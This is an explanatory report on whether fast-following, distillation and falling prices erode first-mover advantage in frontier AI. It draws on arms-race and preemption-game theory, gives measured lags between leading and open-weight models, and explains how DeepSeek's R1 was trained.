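# Fast-following, distillation and price collapse as limits on first-mover advantage in AI

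## What is a first-mover advantage, and why might it push AI developers to rush?

A first-mover advantage in AI is the extra gain a developer gets from reaching a capability before its rivals. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily to build the most capable models, but rivals tend to match each new leader within months. Some of those rivals are fast followers, developers that match a leader's capability soon after seeing it, usually at lower cost. They learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs, and from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The price of any given level of capability also falls quickly. Fast following and falling prices both reduce what a developer gains by leading. Whether they also make developers less inclined to hurry is disputed, in a debate that draws on older theories about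 arms races and about firms that compete to adopt a technology.

### How companies build and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Most are large language models, programs that read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word. The developer first pre-trains the model by feeding it an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into a product by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains increasingly come from work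 after pre-training, which the report takes to include letting a model use more computing power while it answers.

Computing power, or "compute", is the main expense. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the same report.

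Most leading companies keep their models' parameters, also called weights, on their own servers and charge for use through an app or an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. The charge per token is called the token price. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and their users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot take back its design choices and has few ways to trace the versions that spread.

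### Where an advantage could come from

Business researchers have studied first-mover advantage since the 1980s and are less enthusiastic about it than the phrase suggests. Lieberman (2010), in *First mover advantage*, argues that early entry gives a firm a lasting advantage only if at least one of four conditions holds: the firm can keep its technology to itself, it can secure scarce resources before others do, its customers find it difficult or expensive to switch, or its product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it (a network effect). Followers, meanwhile, save on research that the pioneer has already paid for and can see which designs work before committing money. Lieberman adds that a technological lead is especially hard to hold where technology moves fast, because rivals get more chances to overtake the leader.

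The historical record is messy, partly because pioneers that went bankrupt are often missing from the data. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts a 1993 study by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, which used historical sources and found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. Many of the "pioneers" in earlier samples were actually followers. A later study of European mobile operators found that 2G pioneers lost their advantage in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Lieberman now thinks being first is better in some circumstances.

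An AI developer could gain from a lead in several ways, which differ greatly in how long they outlast the lead. The most direct is profit, since the developer can charge more for a better model, and that premium shrinks once a rival matches it. Customers may stay longer, particularly if they have built software around the model. But Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, see few network effects in AI products. They report that users are widely said to switch between models based on cost and convenience, though they grant that there are strong arguments on both sides. Customers' use of the model also produces data, such as records of what people ask for and where the model fails, which the developer can draw on for the next version.

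A better model can also speed up research by writing code and running experiments for the team that builds its successor. If that feedback were strong enough, a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing. The extreme case is called recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson treat this as one possible case for a durable lead but doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and because they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottleneck. Finally, capability may bring power over rivals, through cyber operations or weapons. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals would be a decisive advantage.

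Arguments for haste rely heavily on the faster research and power over rivals that being first could bring. A company that arrives three months late can win back a customer, but a country that is three months late to a decisive weapon may get no second chance. The best-known theories of why people act early out of fear come from the study of war.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended. Other states respond by building up their own forces, and everyone ends up more heavily armed without being any safer.

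Jervis described the choice as a game with four outcomes: both sides hold back, both arm, one arms alone, or the other does. He argued that the dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of holding back while the other side arms. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before responding, but a state that cannot has to act on suspicion. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was so large that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

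Making it less bad to be last can therefore calm such a situation. Jervis gives the example of white Rhodesians in the 1970s. He assumes that each would stay if most others stayed, but that in an exodus each would want to leave early, before property prices collapsed. Guaranteeing a fair price for the property of those who left would make people more likely to stay, because nobody would need to leave before the others.

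Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides this into a question about spending (how many dollars of defence offset a dollar of attacking forces?) and a question about timing (with the forces at hand, is it better to strike or to wait?). Spending mostly affects arms races, and timing mostly affects whether a crisis turns into a war. The second variable is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

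| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observers cannot tell offence from defence | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and striking first pays | The dilemma exists, but states can often find compatible policies |
| Observers can tell offence from defence | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an arms build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

What states believe about offensive advantage matters as much as whether it exists. Before 1914 European governments thought that offence had a large advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Not every later theorist accepts that offensive advantage is always bad for states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. As offensive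 advantage grows in the model, the states' welfare falls and then rises, though they still do best when defence has a strong advantage.

Frontier AI fits the lower row of the table badly, because a model that finds security holes for a defender can find them for an attacker too. A government that watches a rival train a stronger model therefore learns little about the rival's purpose. It is much less clear which column AI belongs in, but American officials already talk as though coming second would be ruinous. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson, who collect these statements, think such talk helps create the dilemma it describes, since each country's investment looks aggressive to the other.

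### The fear of being second

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) tried to model how fear alone could make two rational players attack when neither wants to. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

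In the model, each side either strikes or waits. If both wait, each gets 1, and if both strike, each gets 0. If only one strikes, it gets h, a number between 0 and 1, and the other gets −h. Let P be the probability that the other side strikes regardless, through error or irrationality. Waiting then yields (1 − P) − Ph on average and striking yields (1 − P)h, so waiting is better as long as P is below 1 − h.

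So if h is 0.9, a side that sees more than a one-in-ten chance of an unprovoked attack should strike, but if h is 0.1, the chance has to exceed nine in ten. The players are equally rational and suspicious in both cases, and the only difference is how much the outcome depends on who moves first.

Schelling also found, unexpectedly, that when both sides calculate coolly and know the probabilities, their fears do not reinforce each other. Either the basic danger is large enough to make one of them strike, in which case the other strikes too, or both wait. To get a spiral, he had to assume that each man's chance of shooting rises with his nervousness, or that the decision belongs to a group whose members disagree about how much danger justifies an attack. For an AI company, the counterpart to striking first would be cutting short its tests because a rival might be about to release, although releasing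 a model early attacks nobody. In that case, h would stand for the ground the company loses by being late.

### Preemption games

Economists study a milder form of the same pressure in preemption games. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) define these as games in which each firm decides when to make an irreversible investment. The cost falls with time, which gives firms a reason to wait, but a firm that invests early earns more until the others follow, so waiting is also risky.

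*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyzes how two such firms behave. Suppose that each would choose to adopt in five years if it were sure of going first. If one plans on that date, the other does better to adopt slightly sooner and collect the leader's profits, which gives the first firm a reason to go sooner still. The planned date moves earlier until the extra profit from leading only just covers the extra cost of adopting so early. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) describes the firms at that point as indifferent between leading and following. One of them adopts then, and the other waits until the technology is cheap enough to suit a follower. The leader ends up no better off than the follower because competition to go first has eliminated what it would have gained by waiting.

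Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception when the gain from adopting first is small enough. The two firms can then both wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them better. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. The early scramble is also still an equilibrium, so a small first-mover gain makes waiting possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that when three firms compete, the first two may invest at the same moment if a monopoly is not much more profitable than sharing the market with one other firm. In that case, nobody will pay extra to be strictly first. Both may still invest early to avoid being third. According to Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a tiny head start in a patent race can be enough to preempt rivals altogether if a firm that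 is behind cannot leapfrog the leader. The ability to catch up may therefore be what keeps rivals competing.

### Two hypotheses about short leads

These arguments apply to AI companies only if the first to reach a capability gains something that the second cannot soon recover. Jervis's states could lose their sovereignty, and Fudenberg and Tirole's follower never gets back the profits that the leader earned in the meantime. In AI, the follower's loss depends on what the leader gains. If a rival's release wipes out the leader's price premium after four months, the follower loses four months of premium. If the same four months tie customers to the leader, or speed up its research enough to keep the gap open, the follower loses far more. The number of rounds also matters, because a firm in a preemption game adopts once, whereas an AI developer releases a series of models and can try again months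 after being beaten.

One hypothesis is that short leads weaken the preemptive incentive, which is the incentive to act early because you would be worse off if a rival acted first. Arbel and Tokson make this case for the United States and China. They argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly, so a leader who accelerates often speeds up its competitors too, and no one gains a permanent advantage. They contrast AI with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and unwritten know-how. If a lead in AI is brief and worth little, a country loses little by coming second, so it can take the time to test its systems and regulate them.

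The opposing hypothesis is that short leads produce continual racing, in which firms develop at maximum speed, with no end point, to win or keep a temporary lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this formally in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Neither can win outright, and each earns ongoing profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. When the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits is low, both racing at full speed is an equilibrium and permanent joint restraint is not. At higher risk, pacing (developing more slowly than is possible, so that safety work can keep up) also becomes an equilibrium, and at the highest risk racing is no longer one.

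Much of the disagreement is over whether a developer considering slowing down thinks about a single release or a series of them. When the lag between leader and follower is short, coming second on one release makes little difference, but the small differences accumulate if a developer keeps missing releases. The two hypotheses also predict different responses when a rival catches up. On Arbel and Tokson's reasoning, a company in that position should see less to gain from rushing its next model and spend more time testing it, whereas under continual racing it should bring the release forward.

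## How many months does it take rivals to match a leading model?

Researchers describe how far a follower trails the leader as a lag or a capability gap. The lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same capability level. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on a single date. Dividing the gap by the leader's rate of improvement gives the approximate lag. If the leader improves by two points a month, a follower eight points behind has a lag of about four months.

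In published estimates for 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about five weeks to ten months, depending on the test and on how the researcher measures the lag. The leading American companies are closer together. Since late 2024, a rival has typically needed between two weeks and three and a half months to match the best model from one of them.

### Putting different tests on one scale

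Most of these estimates rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way to score the answers. No single benchmark works for long. Models soon get nearly everything right on an old one, while they all score close to zero on a very hard new one, and the scores don't separate good models from better ones in either case. Few models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks, either.

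Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, is close to item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

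score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. For example, Epoch gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

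Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and ignoring release dates and compute. It can compare the difficulty of different benchmarks because some models have been tested on several. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and Epoch accounts for this when estimating the capability of a model tested only on the harder one. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about fourteen months later. An eight-point gap is the difference between scoring 50% and about 84% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but between 50% and about 65% on one like WeirdML.

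### A worked example

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5. The earlier GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.2) and GPT-5.1 (149.7) all scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

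The capability gap on the same day was about 6 points, measured against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best released model at 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points.

These numbers are much less exact than they look. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.1 thirteen days before Kimi K2.6 came out, and its score of 149.9 is less than 2 points lower. But the first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5, in August 2025, so the same rule puts GLM-5.1 eight months behind, three months more than Kimi K2.6. That difference is not a reasonable estimate of how far Z.ai trailed Moonshot, because the frontier moves in jumps and a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6's score is also uncertain, with an interval from about 148 to 159. At the bottom of that interval, it too would only have matched GPT-5.

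One remedy is to report a range. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts back both to the leading model just above the follower and to the one just below it. By this method, Kimi K2.6 is 153 days behind Gemini 3 Pro and 195 days behind GPT-5 Pro. The paper also fits smooth trend lines to the leader's and the follower's scores and measures the distance between them, which removes the jumps but can hide a real change in pace.

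### Lags between the leading American companies

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. But if OpenAI is deciding whether to hurry a release, its most immediate worry is probably Google and Anthropic. Epoch's table has the data to calculate the lags between these three companies in the same way.

| Company that set the level | ECI | First rival company to match it | ECI | Lag |
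| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, o1 (17 December 2024) | 142.8 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) | 145.1 | 98 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 150.0 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153.5 | 103 days |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 153.7 | 23 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 155.9 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 156.6 | 14 days |
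| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 156.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 157.7 | 14 days |

Two weeks is too short for one company to have built its model in response to the other's. Both must have had their models well under way already, so a lag that short mostly reflects release dates. The differences in score are also tiny compared with the uncertainty, since GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points and both have intervals about 10 points wide. Google and OpenAI are better described as level for most of that winter.

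Other American companies took longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched Gemini 3 Pro after 79 days. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, reached a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed 62 days earlier.

But a company can trail on a general index such as the ECI while leading in the work that customers pay most for. Anthropic never had the top-scoring released model in Epoch's table between November 2025 and May 2026. Yet in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put its annualised revenue above $65 billion by August. They credit coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own.

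### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about 7 ECI points. For the period from January 2026, its figure is four months and 8 points, which makes Kimi K2.6 slightly slower than average. The increase may not mean much, because Epoch revises old scores as new results come in. In its October table, OpenAI's o3 scored about 144, some 6 points below GPT-5. By May 2026, o3's score had risen to 147, less than 3 points below GPT-5.

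The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) concluded that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and kept some of the tasks from developers. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a public benchmark but trailed by more on two that were mostly or entirely private. On GPQA Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90% and Opus 4.6 got 91%. On a set of abstract puzzles that is mostly unpublished, DeepSeek V4 got 46% and Opus 4.6 got 63%. On CAISI's own private programming test, DeepSeek V4 got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%.

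A separate comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found the same pattern. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. These figures are based on the months between the first closed model and the first open one to reach each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart.

The obvious explanation, though neither comparison proves it, is that developers tune their models to public tests by training on leaked questions or very similar problems. Followers may do more of this, since a leader with many business customers has other ways to learn its model's weaknesses. Private tests also tend to include different tasks, such as longer pieces of work or more unfamiliar puzzles, and open models could be worse at those. And when testers send private questions to an outside host so that the developer never sees them, a badly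 configured host can lower the open model's score.

Estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities mostly fall between those two figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as four-month-old closed models on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack on its own, it only matched a model nearly seven months old. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks its setup slightly underrates open models.

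By October 2026 GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, it arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months across 291 tasks, The Decoder reported. These results are fairly consistent, given that different teams used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag outside hacking, of about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

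### Had Kimi K3 caught up?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters it was by far the largest open-weight model, and many people thought the chase was over. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described China as rapidly erasing America's lead. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early the next year. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, whereas some experts had put it at three years or more in 2022. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had just released a new model of its own.)

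In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI claimed less than the model's admirers did, writing that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three competing models were less than two months old.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, roughly level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The author scaling01 uses that index to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, but gets 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary ECI score of 155.5.

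Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. scaling01 estimates that agentic work and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder reported that K3 came first, well ahead of Fable 5, in a contest where people vote on web-page code. But K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. Moonshot's own list of benchmarks had no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics.

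K3 also trailed the best models in cyber tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control, whereas the best models did so on about 20.

So K3 had caught up in some kinds of coding, but plainly not in mathematics or hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi points out that its preliminary ECI is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and suspects that its practical performance was about what you'd expect from a Kimi model of that size. Distillation probably contributed, though neither commentator thinks it explains everything.

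### Models that only their developers can test

All of these lags are measured from when the leader releases or announces a model, but the developer has the model before then, sometimes long before. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that did most to convince people that the gap had closed, came out between those dates. Its ECI score of 139.9 was 3 points below that of o1, the best model then on sale, but more than 7 below that of the o3 version OpenAI eventually released.

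Anthropic's documentation shows, as scaling01 notes, that employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Even then, only selected partners could use it. Epoch AI found the model about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. scaling01 estimates its overall ECI at 161, well above Kimi K3's score three months later.

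Followers have unreleased models too, so some of the time that models spend unreleased cancels out. scaling01 still thinks the published lags are too short, partly because American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add another month. The other reason is that in July 2026 these companies seemed to be holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them. However, Anthropic did release Fable 5.1 at the start of September.

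For prices and customers, the lag between releases is the right measure, because nobody can buy an unreleased model. If a developer hopes to gain by using the model to speed up research, its lead starts when its own staff get the model, and outsiders have very little data on when that happens.

Also, a lag measured today covers only leads that a follower has already closed. It shows how long ago a leading model reached the follower's current level, but predicting how long the current leader will stay ahead requires a forecast, because the lag doesn't measure that directly. In scaling01's central estimates, Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level about 8.6 months after its launch if Moonshot keeps to its own trend, and 11 months after launch on the trend for China as a whole. Both are longer than the backward-looking figures for K3.

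### The trend since 2023

On the ECI, open-weight models closed most of the gap during 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released that April, only matched the level OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached thirteen months earlier. DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, was 34 days behind o1. The 17-benchmark comparison also shows the gap at its smallest around that date and growing since, which is consistent with Epoch's averages of three and then four months.

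The Artificial Analysis index shows nearly the opposite history. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used it to measure the lag of each open model that beat all earlier open ones. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, just before its supposed low point, and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides a third series, based on the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Raschka dates each model from the day its weights became public, whereas scaling01 dated Kimi K3 from its announcement.

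| Open-weight model | Lag on the ECI | Lag on Artificial Analysis indexes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.5 months | 9.8 months (Intelligence Index) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 1.1 months | 4.3 months (Progress Index) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months (Intelligence Index); 3.1 months (Progress Index) |

Artificial Analysis gives longer lags than the ECI for the two older models and shorter ones for Kimi K3, so the choice of index is enough to reverse the trend. This is partly because yaroslavvb scored old models on today's hard tests. The 2023 models bunch together near the bottom, where yaroslavvb warns that their order is noisy. Cloutier and colleagues argue that using one fixed set of benchmarks for every period is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to its own era. The ECI is less affected by this problem because it estimates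 how hard each test is and can link old tests to new ones. That is a reason to trust its results for 2024 and 2025 more, although the low point in January 2025 is partly due to o3 not yet being on sale.

The most recent figures are Raschka's. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases a better model, so estimates made a few weeks apart can differ by a month with no change in anyone's abilities.

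On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. American companies that publish their weights trail by about three months more than Chinese companies that do, so an estimate for "open-weight models" in late 2026 is effectively an estimate for Chinese ones. A comparison of the two countries also has to include China's closed models.

The Chinese lag may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. On Raschka's index, the lag would reach nine months in June 2027 if no Chinese developer had released a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro by then.

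## What did DeepSeek's releases of 2025 show?

Open-weight models came closest to the leaders on the ECI in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, only four months earlier, and hid its working from users. DeepSeek published R1's weights and charged about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company ever had.

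R1 showed that a rival can reproduce a new training method within months and sell the resulting model for much less. But DeepSeek's next models were further behind OpenAI and the other leaders, at least in the US government's tests.

### V3, the model underneath

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a mixture-of-experts model it had released in December 2024 to much less attention. Most of V3's parameters are in separate blocks, called experts, and in each layer the model sends a token through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, which makes V3 far cheaper to train and run than if each token used all of them.

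DeepSeek's engineers saved computing power in other ways too. They compressed the record of earlier text that the model holds in memory, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and had chips exchange data while calculating. Overlapping these two tasks mattered because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slower links between chips than the H100s that export controls kept out of China.

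According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks and much better than both in competition mathematics. Claude was better at fixing real software, solving 51% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified compared with V3's 42%.

### How R1 learned to reason

Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers. DeepSeek suspected that examples written by people would limit a model, since they tend to leave out the checking and backtracking involved in solving a hard problem. For its experimental model R1-Zero, it skipped the examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's pre-trained version. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

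*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple rewards used to train the model. A program checked whether a mathematical answer matched the known result, or whether code passed a set of tests. The model earned a further reward for putting its working in the right format, but nobody graded the working itself.

DeepSeek used an algorithm from its own earlier research, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One training step goes like this:

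1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The algorithm compares each answer with the other 15 to the same question, by calculating its advantage: A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

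The adjustment in step 4 has two brakes. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so there is no added benefit to making a good answer much more likely all at once. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and updated the reference copy every 400 steps.

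If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so GRPO needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Before this training, V3's base model got 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A model with a 15.6% chance of answering a question correctly has a 93% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts, compared with only 15% for a model that has a 1% chance on each attempt.

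An older algorithm, PPO, requires a second model, usually about as big as the first, to predict from a partial answer what reward the finished answer will earn. This second model adds a lot of computation, and it predicts poorly for long reasoning because the first model may later revise its earlier steps. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Guo and colleagues found that PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test once they had tuned PPO carefully, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less computation and less tuning.

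Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this behaviour as emerging from the rewards alone. That is probably right for most of the training, but "wait" became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. Scores and answer lengths jumped at that point, so the higher limit probably caused some of the late change.

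R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 examples of correct reasoning and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then trained the base model again on all of these examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models. R1 scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the replies, the score rose from 25% to 88%.

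| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

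R1 improved most over V3 on problems with checkable answers, where it caught up with o1. Reinforcement learning did little for factual recall, and R1 stayed 17 points behind o1 there. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is difficult to access from mainland China.

### Knowing that it could be done

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but it couldn't sell the model without revealing to competitors that the approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile: after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put far more effort into trying.

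A rival's product can save a company money even if the rival publishes no details. To use invented numbers, suppose a company has several ideas for making models reason, each with a one-in-five chance of working, and a serious attempt at any of them costs $10 million. It should expect to spend $50 million per success. If a rival's product raises the chance for one of those ideas to four in five, the expected cost falls to $12.5 million. The follower also avoids the months it would have spent on the ideas that fail.

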